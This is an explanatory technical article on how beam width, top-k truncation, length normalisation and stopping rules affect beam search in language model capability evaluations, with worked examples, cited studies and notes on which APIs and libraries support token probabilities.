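# Beam search in capability evaluations of language models: what beam width and top-k truncation change

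## What a model's probabilities are and what an evaluation asks of them

Beam search is a method for finding the outputs to which a language model assigns the highest probability. It extends several candidate texts in parallel, one small piece at a time, and after each step keeps only the B highest-scoring candidates, where B is the beam width. The version discussed here also uses top-k truncation, which limits the choice of next piece to the k most probable. Beam search goes back to work by Bruce Lowerre in 1976 and became a standard tool in speech recognition and machine translation.

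*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes beam search as largely abandoned in conversational systems, because it tends to return short, bland or repetitive text in open-ended writing. It can still be useful to evaluators who want to know what a model can produce, since they have little need for lively prose and may want the high-probability outputs that a few random samples would miss. Its best-documented use in evaluation is measuring how much training text a model has memorised. It is less clear whether beam search helps measure problem-solving ability, largely because a probable output may not be correct.

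### From logits to the probability of a whole output

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

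Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing, and a gap of one always means a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Because an exponential is never zero, the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a nonzero probability.

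To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given all the text before it. If the first token is the 0.665 token above and the next two have probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.665 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.30. A complete output ends with a special end token, whose probability is also included in the product. Without it, the product is the probability that an output begins with these tokens, which equals the sum of the probabilities of all complete outputs that begin with them.

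These products shrink quickly. An output of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.2, has a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁵⁰. Standard double-precision arithmetic would round that to zero, so all outputs with probabilities this small would tie. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. For the three-token case, the sum is −0.41 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −1.21, and the exponential of −1.21 is 0.30, the original product. The 500-token output gets a score of about −805, which a computer can store easily. The ranking stays the same because a larger probability always has a larger logarithm.

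### Decoding procedures

A decoding procedure is the rule, including all its settings, that turns next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so a token with probability 0.45 comes up in about 45% of draws.

Three common settings reshape the probabilities before the draw. Temperature divides all the logits by a constant: a value below 1 favours the leading tokens, and a value above 1 flattens the distribution. Top-k truncation allows only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, a step called renormalisation. Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of survivors varies from step to step. Here is what each does to one invented distribution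 over four tokens, with figures rounded:

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Beam search has no row because it compares partial outputs by their accumulated probability and carries the B best forward, rather than settling on one token at a time. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that beam search is deterministic, like greedy decoding, so in theory the same model and prompt give the same output every time. In practice, hosted models can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because the provider processes requests in batches, according to *Automated Evaluation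 of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed testing bodies.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable output, because the most probable token at one step can lead to less probable options later. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They prompted the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with the first 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether it would generate the next 50. Greedy decoding matched the text for 36 tokens, but the next correct token ranked second, so it chose a different token and never returned to the text. Had it chosen the correct token there, every remaining correct token would have ranked first. The correct 50-token continuation had a 16.2% chance of appearing in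 a single random sample (with k = 40) and was more probable than the greedy output.

### What a capability evaluation is after

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as solve a class of mathematics problems or find a flaw in software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes this from a propensity evaluation, which measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A model's performance on a particular test can differ from its underlying ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The word "tried" is not meant literally, since the evaluator has to arrange the conditions under which success would show.

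That effort is called elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes elicitation experiments as ways to unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompts that encourage a model to break a task down, access to tools such as a command line, and software that guides the model through rounds of refinement. Another technique is to generate several candidate responses and choose the best, which makes decoding part of elicitation. AISI mainly worries about underestimating models, because a tester who asks once, with a plain prompt, may miss what a skilled or malicious user could get. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

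An evaluator who tunes prompts and settings on the same items that produce the final score will instead overstate the model's capability, so the International Network recommends separate items for tuning and reporting. It also points out that elicitation need not aim at the upper limit of that capability. An evaluator interested in everyday reliability should elicit the performance that users would see.

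In either case, the score describes the model and the procedure together. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report capabilities, argues that a capability claim made without the elicitation conditions is a claim about a testing configuration. This seems right, and decoding is one of the easier conditions to leave out.

### Three questions about one distribution

A model and a prompt define a probability distribution over complete outputs. An evaluator may want to know which output is most likely, how often a certain kind of output appears, or whether a given budget is enough to obtain a certain output. The literature often doesn't distinguish these questions. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), equates decoding with selecting the most probable sequence, which addresses only the first question.

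Suppose a weak model has to multiply 17 by 24. The right answer is 408. The model can blurt out a number or write out its working, and it spreads its probability like this:

| Complete outputs | How many | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare number 398 (wrong) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary worked solutions ending in 408 (right) | 60 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Worked solutions ending in a wrong number | 319 | 0.001 | 0.319 |
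| A solution by difference of squares, ending in 408 (right) | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The most likely output (the mode) is wrong, and a perfect search for the mode would return it. It is eight times as probable as any single correct output, but the correct outputs have a total probability of 0.601, so a random draw is right about six times in ten. A benchmark that graded only the mode would give the model 0 on this item. Average accuracy over many draws would be about 0.60, and a rule that counts the item as solved if any of five draws is right would count it as solved with probability 0.99. The difference-of-squares solution has a less than 10% chance of appearing in 100 draws and a 95% chance of appearing in about 3,000.

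The numbers are invented, but the pattern should be common wherever one answer has many wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, noticed it in multiple-choice tests, where "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single idea, letting a worse option rank first. When a model writes out its reasoning, the probability of one answer is split far more widely. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, define the support for an answer as the sum of the probabilities of every reasoning trace that reaches it. They argue that methods favouring the most likely full transcript optimise the wrong quantity, because they make different derivations of the same answer compete with each other.

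Better training would not necessarily fix this. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a model that reproduces its data distribution perfectly can have a bad mode. For example, a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, while a small share of the abstracts in the training data are junk drawn from only ten texts. Each good abstract is so improbable that the mode will be junk unless the junk share stays below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Sampling from that model would almost never produce junk. Yoshida and colleagues also computed exact modes for real, though now old, models. For the base model LLaMA-7B, the most probable output was an empty text for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For two versions trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%.

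Random noise can also make the mode better than a typical sample. In another of their examples, a model writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with probability 1/10. The most probable story has no errors, while sampled stories average ten, and about one in 38,000 has none.

### Which tool answers which question

Finding a model's most likely output requires search. Checking every candidate is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10²²⁵ outputs of 50 tokens. Beam search is a practical approximation, but it isn't guaranteed to find the most likely output. Sampling is a poor substitute because even if the leading token had probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, a random draw would follow that path only about once in 2,900 attempts.

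To measure how often a model produces a certain kind of output, an evaluator needs to sample outputs or sum the probabilities of all outputs of that kind. Sampling many outputs and counting works well unless the event is rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that plain sampling becomes computationally infeasible at probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Such events can still matter because models receive far more queries in deployment than in testing, which is the starting point of *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A behaviour absent from every test may therefore appear in use.

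The alternative is to list distinct outputs of the relevant kind and add up their exact probabilities. The sum is a lower bound, because including any missing outputs could only raise it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. It lists three continuations of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* under the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 1. The greedy continuation has probability 0.1477 and differs slightly from the book. The exact text has probability 0.1431, and a third close variant has 0.0671. The greedy output would fail an exact-match check, even though the model produces the exact text in about one in seven draws and either the exact text or a close variant in at least 35% of draws.

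A search can also bound the frequency from above. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that explores outputs in order of probability and checks each complete one for a property, such as containing no private data. The total probability of the outputs that pass is the lower bound, and adding all the unexplored probability gives the upper bound. A frequency holds for only one decoding procedure, since changing the temperature changes the frequency.

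Under plain sampling, every token has a nonzero probability, so a model would eventually produce any text given enough draws. Asking whether it can produce a particular output is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of draws. If one draw succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero. Evaluators usually call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of draws and is unrelated to top-k truncation. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can mislead. On a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, an untuned model reached a perfect score when given 8,192 attempts at each. The paper attributes much of this to lucky guessing and proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a stated fraction of attempts, so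 that the score depends on how often the model succeeds.

A small number of draws has the opposite weakness, because it can miss correct paths that have a low probability. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes pass@k as testing whether a correct path exists anywhere in the model's output distribution, but it uses only eight draws, which would miss a path with a 1% probability more than 90% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) is more careful. It classes a problem as out of reach if 256 draws would have at most a 40% chance of producing a correct answer, which means a one-draw probability of at most about 0.2%, and it states that the cut-offs are conventions.

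The same formula also gives the number of draws needed for a chosen chance of success. The passage that greedy decoding missed has a 16.2% chance per draw, so 17 draws are enough for a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no general threshold, reasoning that a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may be intolerable for someone's personal details.

For models that work through long tasks with tools, the budget is more often a number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that success on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. If a score is still rising at the budget limit, it is a lower bound on what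 the model can do.

Search also uses compute, so an evaluator can compare it with sampling at equal compute. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a beam search of width 20 takes roughly as much compute as sampling 20 outputs. In the multiplication example, 20 draws would almost certainly include a right answer. So would a list of the 20 most probable outputs, which would contain the output "398" and 19 correct solutions. The difference-of-squares solution has a 2% chance of appearing among the draws but cannot make the list, because 61 outputs are more probable.

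## Running a beam search step by step

A beam search starts from a prompt and builds its list of probable outputs one token at a time. In the form that Cooper and colleagues describe, it works like this:

1. Start with the prompt as the only partial output and give it a score of 0, the logarithm of 1.
2. Run the model on every partial output in the beam (the set kept so far) to get the probability of each possible next token.
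3. Extend each partial output by each possible token, adding the new token's log probability to the score.
4. Pool all the extensions, rank them by score, keep the best B and discard the rest. This is pruning.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a stopping rule applies or the outputs reach a maximum length.
6. Return the best output, or all B of them, with their scores.

Because step 4 ranks the whole pool together, one partial output may have several surviving extensions while another has none. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 20, the pool has 640,000 candidates, but a program only has to consider the B most probable next tokens after each partial output. These are enough because only B candidates survive, even if they all extend the same partial output.

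Greedy decoding runs the model once per token. Beam search runs it once per token for each partial output in the beam, so a beam of width B takes about B times as much computation. For a 50-token output at width 20, that is 981 runs instead of 50 (the first step needs only one run because the beam holds only the prompt). The waiting time may grow by less, because a graphics processor can handle several partial outputs at once, but memory use grows with the width.

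With a fixed rule for ties, beam search is deterministic, but the probabilities it uses can vary slightly between runs, even on an evaluator's own machine. According to the documentation for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, logits can vary with the other requests in a batch, or with whether the prompt is already in the cache, unless the operator turns on a deterministic mode. Such a small shift usually changes nothing, but if the candidates ranked B and B + 1 are almost level, it can swap them, and the search explores different text from then on.

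### A search that misses the best output

Suppose a model writes outputs of exactly three tokens. The first is A, B1 or C, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. (B1 is just a token and has nothing to do with the width B.) The options for the second token depend on the first:

- After A, the token a has probability 0.40, and six others have 0.12, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.08.
- After B1, the tokens a, b and c have 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02.

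After A-a, the third token is certain to be x. After B1-a, and also after B1-b, it is x, y or z, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. At B = 2 and with no truncation, the search runs as follows:

| Step | Leading candidates and their probabilities | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.50, B1 0.45, C 0.05 | A, B1 |
| 2 | B1-a 0.225, B1-b 0.216, A-a 0.200, A-b 0.060 | B1-a, B1-b |
| 3 | B1-a-x 0.090, B1-b-x 0.086, B1-a-y 0.079 | B1-a-x, B1-b-x |

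As log probabilities, the scores of B1-a and A-a are −1.49 and −1.61.

The search returns B1-a-x, which has a probability of 0.090. The mode is A-a-x, which has a probability of 0.50 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.200, more than twice as high. This is a search error, meaning that the search missed a more probable output than the one it returned. Greedy decoding, which is the same search at width 1, would have found A-a-x.

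The mistake happens at step 2, where the search drops A-a because it ranks third and the beam keeps only two partial outputs. A partial output's score equals the total probability of all the complete outputs that begin with it. B1-a scores higher than A-a (0.225 against 0.200), but its probability is split among three endings, while A-a has only one. The search can't take this into account when it prunes because it hasn't yet computed the probabilities for the third token.

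Cooper and colleagues point out that beam search keeps a continuation only if it ranks among the top candidates at every step. They expect memorised passages to do so, since a model gives them unusually high probability throughout. But a single improbable token can remove a passage if enough other candidates score higher at that step.

The returned list doesn't show whether the search missed a more probable text. An evaluator with a particular text in mind can check by computing its exact probability in a single pass, without generating anything (teacher-forced scoring). If that text is more probable than the best output found, the search has made an error.

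### What "beam search, width 5" leaves open

Every output in the example has three tokens. Real outputs end at different points, and the width alone then no longer determines the result.

Adding a token can never raise the probability of an output, so ranking by total probability favours short outputs. Many programs correct for this with length normalisation, which divides the log probability by a power of the length:

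score(y) = log P(y) / |y|^α

Here y is the output, |y| is its length in tokens and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 there is no correction, and at α = 1 the score is the average log probability per token. For example, a 4-token output with probability 0.10 has a log probability of −2.30, and a 10-token output with probability 0.05 has a log probability of −3.00, so the shorter output ranks higher at α = 0. At α = 1 their scores are −0.58 and −0.30, so the longer output ranks higher. The order changes at an α of about 0.29.

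Unfinished outputs at the same step all have the same length, so length normalisation doesn't affect how they rank against each other. It can change the ranking once the program compares finished outputs of different lengths.

Hugging Face's *Generation*, the reference page for the widely used Transformers library, calls the exponent `length_penalty`. Despite the name, a positive value favours longer outputs, because log probabilities are negative. vLLM, another open-source program for running models, sets the exponent to 1 by default, so an evaluator who wants the most probable output has to change it to 0.

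Libraries may also count length differently. vLLM leaves the end-of-text token out of the count. For most current language models, it stores the prompt and the output in one list of tokens, and its formula appears to count the whole list. If so, a long prompt nearly cancels the length correction. After a 1,000-token prompt, the two outputs above would count as 1,004 and 1,010 tokens, and the shorter one would score higher even at α = 1.

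When a candidate produces the end-of-text token, a program can leave it in the beam, where it takes up one of the B places, or move it to a separate list. Cooper and colleagues instead discard any candidate that ends before the last step, because they are looking for continuations of a fixed length. The program also has to check for the right token, since a chat model may end its turn with a different token from the one that marks the end of a document. Hugging Face's end-token setting accepts a list for this reason.

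The maximum length can also decide the result. SGLang generates at most 128 new tokens by default, which is enough for a short quotation but cuts off most worked solutions. When a search hits its limit, some outputs are usually unfinished. Their scores don't yet include the probability of ending there, which gives them an advantage over finished outputs. Some programs return only finished outputs, and others return whatever scores highest. Hugging Face also has an option that forces an end token at the limit.

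A few other settings in the same library can change the results of a search. Turning on `do_sample` with several beams makes the search random. Setting `no_repeat_ngram_size` to 3 forbids any three-token phrase from appearing twice, so the search cannot return a song with a repeated chorus. By default the library returns only one sequence, even if the search has found B.

### When the search stops

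Papers often describe a version of beam search that popular software doesn't run. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the two common versions in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022).

In the version called vanilla beam search, finished and unfinished outputs are ranked together for the same B places, where B is the beam width. The search stops when finished outputs fill all B places. Until then, better candidates can still displace a finished output. Much of the research literature assumes this version.

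The other version is first come, first served. The program moves finished outputs to a separate list and keeps B unfinished ones at every step. When the list has B entries, the search stops, returns the best entry and discards everything unfinished. Kasai and colleagues found this rule in both Transformers and fairseq, another popular library. At most B candidates can be finished at each step, so such programs take the best 2B to be sure of having B unfinished ones.

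The two versions give different results in this invented case, again at width 2. After one token, the beam holds X (0.60) and Y (0.30). X can end there, with a total probability of 0.10, or continue with one more token, with a total of 0.50. If it continues, it is certain to end after that token. Y can end there with a total of 0.09, and each of its possible continuations has a total of 0.08 or less.

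The first come, first served search now has two finished outputs, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.09. It stops and returns the one with probability 0.10, discarding a partial output that was five times as probable. The vanilla search keeps the longer X (0.50) and the finished X (0.10), takes one more step, and returns the output with probability 0.50.

Kasai and colleagues propose a fix, a patience factor p. The search stops when the list of finished outputs has p × B entries instead of B. In the invented case, p = 1.5 would require three finished outputs, and the third would be the one with probability 0.50. The change takes one line of code and separates how long the search runs from how many partial outputs it keeps.

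They tested the different rules on translation and news summarisation with BART models, which are small by current standards. The widths were 5 for translation, 4 for the CNN/Dailymail summaries and 6 for the XSUM ones. Higher scores are better in all three columns, which show a selection of the results:

| Decoding procedure | English to Polish (COMET) | CNN/Dailymail (ROUGE-L) | XSUM (ROUGE-L) |
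|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 46.0 | 30.7 | 34.3 |
| Vanilla beam search | 52.7 | 28.0 | 33.1 |
| First come, first served | 52.1 | 30.3 | 34.4 |
| First come, first served, with patience factor | 53.0 | 31.2 | 35.4 |

The choice of beam search version hardly matters for translation. On the CNN/Dailymail summaries, it changes the score by 2.3 points at the same width, and vanilla beam search does clearly worse than greedy decoding. Two papers that both report "beam search, width 4" could get different scores just because they used different versions.

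Kasai and colleagues used a patience factor of p = 2 for translation and p = 0.5 for summaries, so the summaries improved when the search stopped sooner. They scored translations on quality and summaries on how closely they matched human-written ones. Their patience factors are therefore less useful to an evaluator looking for the most probable outputs, who should let the search run longer even if the text gets worse.

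Hugging Face now documents three stopping rules under the setting `early_stopping`. With `True`, the search stops once it has B complete candidates. With `False`, it applies a heuristic and stops when a better candidate is very unlikely. With `"never"`, it stops only when there can't be a better candidate, which seems the safest choice for an evaluator.

Without length normalisation, a beam search can safely stop once a finished output is more probable than every unfinished one in the beam, because an unfinished output can only lose probability as it grows. *Best-First Beam Search* (2020) compares several methods that provably return the same result as the full search while running the model less often. With length normalisation, the same stopping rule is no longer safe, because an output's score can rise as it gets longer. One of the paper's shortcuts for this case does not guarantee the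 same result as the full search.

No stopping rule could have prevented the error in the three-token example, because pruning had already removed the best output.

Searches for text of a fixed length need a stopping rule less, but they can still stop early. Cooper and colleagues, who use top-k truncation, skip the last pruning and return up to B × k candidates. They count a passage as extractable if its matching candidates have a total probability of at least 0.001. With B = 20 and k = 40, there are at most 800 candidates, so if the probability of the most likely partial output falls below 0.001/800, or one in 800,000, the total can't reach the threshold and the program stops.

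### Which commercial models return next-token probabilities

A token-level search depends on step 2, which an outside evaluator often can't carry out on a commercial model. The interface has to return log probabilities for several candidate tokens, not only the chosen one. It also has to accept a partial output and continue from exactly that point.

An interface that returns the 20 most probable tokens can support a search of width up to 20, or up to 19 if finished outputs go onto a separate list, because one of the 20 tokens may be the end token. It cannot reproduce the top-k truncation with k = 40 that Cooper and colleagues use, since renormalisation requires all 40 probabilities. The number of requests is another obstacle. If each request extends one partial output by one token, a 50-token output at width 5 takes 246 requests, and a 2,000-token solution takes about 10,000.

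OpenAI's interface returns log probabilities for at most 20 tokens per step, according to SGLang's documentation, but it does not offer them for every model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove all requests for log probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which the guide lists as the most intelligent of the family, do not. The available log probabilities therefore come from a model with its reasoning switched off, which may be much less capable than the model people normally use.

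The documented options don't always work either. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested several earlier models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidates per step, the most the user tried. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one candidate but gave a server error when asked for two. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 had started working with 20 but GPT-5.4-mini still failed. It makes sense to test the exact model before planning an evaluation around it.

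Google offered log probabilities for its Gemini models, then withdrew them from newer ones. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The reference documentation for LangChain, a library for building applications on such models, gives a range of 1 to 20 candidates per step. A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to two preview models had stopped working from one day to the next. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and a reply on Google's forum said that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log probabilities. The feature still worked for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

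Anthropic lets developers send requests to its Claude models in OpenAI's format. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that this route ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves the corresponding response field empty. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it also rejects any temperature below 1, so developers can't set the temperature to zero for greedy decoding and can only sample.

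Outside evaluators therefore can't run a token-level beam search on several of the most capable commercial models, though a developer's own staff could. A search that ranks whole reasoning steps with a separately trained scorer doesn't need token probabilities. For searches that do, the practical choice is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Running one gives an evaluator the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

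### What open-source libraries support

Version 5 of the Transformers library still includes standard beam search but no longer has diverse beam search built in. Diverse beam search splits the beam into groups and penalises them for resembling each other. According to *Num_beam_groups removed in V5?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, users can still load it as separate code.

vLLM also has beam search and returns as many sequences as the beam is wide. It may be slow at large widths. An automated answer in *I try to change the beam size when using beam search*, a thread on vLLM's forum, attributes this partly to recent versions running the search outside the core engine. The answer suggests turning on prefix caching, which saves the program from reprocessing text that it has already read.

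NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM also supports beam search, but according to the *Sampling* page of its documentation, users should turn off overlap scheduling and CUDA graphs, two features that normally speed up generation. `best_of` sets the beam width, and `n` sets the number of outputs to return.

SGLang can return log probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each step, so an evaluator could write a search on top of it. That may no longer be necessary. According to 0dev's third-party summary, *SGLang v0.5.19 Released with New Model Support and Performance Optimizations*, v0.5.19 added beam search.

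xLLM has a setting for how many next tokens to consider after each partial output, and by default it equals the beam width. This limit is separate from the `top_k` setting for sampling, so an evaluator who changes only `top_k` should not assume that the search has changed with it.

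## Choosing the beam width

*Foundations of Large Language Models* advises that a beam width of 2 to 5 is usually enough, because wider beams require more computation and bring diminishing gains. A wider beam can also make results worse. It can return a less probable output than a narrower beam would, and even when it finds a more probable output, that output may be a worse answer.

### How a wider beam can lose the best output

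In the three-token example from the previous section, the most probable output is A-a-x, with a probability of 0.200. Greedy decoding (B = 1) finds it, a beam of width 2 loses it, and a beam of width 3 finds it again:

| B | Kept after step 1 | Kept after step 2 | Output returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A-a | A-a-x (0.200) |
| 2 | A, B1 | B1-a, B1-b | B1-a-x (0.090) |
| 3 | A, B1, C | B1-a, B1-b, A-a | A-a-x (0.200) |

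A wider beam has more places, but also more candidates competing for them. At width 1, the search drops B1 after the first step, so A-a never competes with B1's extensions. At width 2, the search keeps B1, whose two best extensions fill both places, so A-a is dropped before the third step can reveal that it leads to the best output. At width 3, there is room for A-a as well, and C, the candidate added at this width, is too improbable to displace it.

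In a longer search, an output can disappear and reappear several times as the beam width grows. This eventually stops because beam search returns the mode if the beam is wide enough, as Zenn and Geiping (2026) note in *When are likely answers right?*.

A beam of width B keeps every output with a probability of at least 1/B, provided that the search ranks by total probability and doesn't stop early. For example, a beam of width 5 keeps any output with a probability of at least 0.20. The beginning of an output is always at least as probable as the whole, so it also has a probability of at least 0.20 at every step. The probabilities of all partial outputs of the same length add up to at most 1, so no more than five of them can be that probable, and the output always ranks in the top five.

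An evaluator can also use this to confirm some results. If the best output on the list has a probability of at least 1/B, it must be the mode, because any more probable output would have survived too. In the example, the search at width 3 finds A-a-x but is too narrow to prove that it is the mode, and a width of 5 would be enough.

The guarantee is useful for short answers and for well-memorised text. The Pythia passage that greedy decoding missed has a probability of 16.2%, so a beam width of 6 is certain to find it. A worked solution of several hundred tokens may have a probability far below 10⁻⁵⁰, so no practical width is guaranteed to find it.

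### Search errors and bad modes

A poor result from beam search can come from a search error or from the model giving a poor output a higher probability than a good one. Researchers often call the second cause a model error, although a perfectly trained model can also have a bad mode, as the earlier example of the junk abstracts showed. A wider beam tends to reduce search errors, which can expose a bad mode that a narrower search would have missed.

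An evaluator who has a good answer can often tell a search error from a model error by scoring that answer with teacher forcing. Suppose the search returns a poor output with a log probability of −20. If the good answer scores −15, the search has made an error, and a wider beam may fix it. If the good answer scores −30, a wider beam might still add it to the list of candidates, but even a perfect search would rank it below the poor output.

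The test has limits. A good answer may have many wordings, and the evaluator may score one of the less probable ones. Both problems can also occur at once, with the good answer scoring higher than the output found but lower than a bad mode that the search also missed.

### Why translations got worse

The clearest evidence of bad modes comes from machine translation. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) tested a range of beam widths on translation systems for eight language pairs. It measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. As the beam widened, quality improved at first and then fell in almost every case. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian.

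Translation quality fell with wider beams mainly because they gave shorter translations. Length normalisation raised the best score for five of the eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still fell at larger widths.

Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) studied why wider beams can lower translation scores in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, using a small Chinese-to-English system. They found that wider beams reach the end token earlier because they explore more candidates. Ranking by total probability then favours the short ones. BLEU also penalises short translations. At width 5, the system's translations were 87% as long as the human ones, which by itself cuts the score by about 14%. The lower score also partly reflects missing content, since, as Yang and colleagues point out, a translation only 75% as long as it should be must have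 left something out.

They then changed the score that ranks the outputs. One version predicts the translation's length and penalises outputs that fall short of it. With this version, the test score was 35.8 for widths of around 15 and 36.2 for widths of around 40, compared with 32.9 for the ordinary search at width 5. Quality no longer fell as the beam widened, which suggests that the earlier drop was caused by the ranking score and not by a fault in the wide search.

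Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) went further in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* and computed the actual mode for each of 2,169 English sentences translated into German. Their method starts with the probability of the translation that beam search found. It then explores the possible translations one branch at a time and abandons a branch as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. Nothing is lost by this, because adding tokens can only lower the probability. The results were striking:

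| Decoding procedure | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Sentences with an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, B = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation (the mode) was empty for more than half of the sentences they tested. Beam search did well only because it usually missed the mode. Even at B = 100, which took ten times as long as B = 10, it missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences. They conclude that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

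An empty output can be the most probable output even when its probability is very low. Suppose a good translation has 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7. Its total probability is 0.7³⁰, or about 0.00002. If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.0005 at the first step, the empty translation is more than 20 times as probable as the good one. A beam of width 10 will still drop the empty translation at that step if at least ten possible first words have a probability above 0.0005, which is probably the case.

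The mode was empty more often for longer sentences, and for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens. A larger and better-trained system had fewer empty modes (25.8%) and fewer search errors at width 10 (32.1%).

Stahlberg and Byrne also ran exact searches with the translation length fixed, on the roughly half of the sentences for which this was feasible. Exact search scored 37.9 when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, and 37.0 when they fixed it to the length that beam search had chosen. Ordinary beam search at width 10 also scored 37.0. With the length fixed, a more thorough search did not lower the score, but it did little to improve it.

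### The modes of language models

Yoshida and colleagues adapted the same exact search to language models with seven billion parameters and found the empty modes mentioned earlier. These were common for the base model LLaMA-7B and much rarer for Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it with further training.

Whether the mode was empty depended strongly on the type of question. When the base model's mode was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the empty modes mostly came from open-ended questions. As with the junk abstracts, Yoshida and colleagues' explanation is that an open-ended question has so many good answers that each is very improbable. They saw the same pattern in a translation model, where an empty output became less probable as sentences got longer, but the probability of any particular good translation fell much faster.

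Yoshida's dissertation, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), compares the mode for each instruction with five random samples. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the mode tended to be empty only when the samples had low probabilities on average. An evaluator could therefore draw a few samples before running a search, and trust the mode less if every sample is very improbable.

Modes that weren't empty were often good, but Alpaca's mode was the text "<nooutput>" for 46 of the 1,000 instructions. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, and the base model's mode often repeated the prompt.

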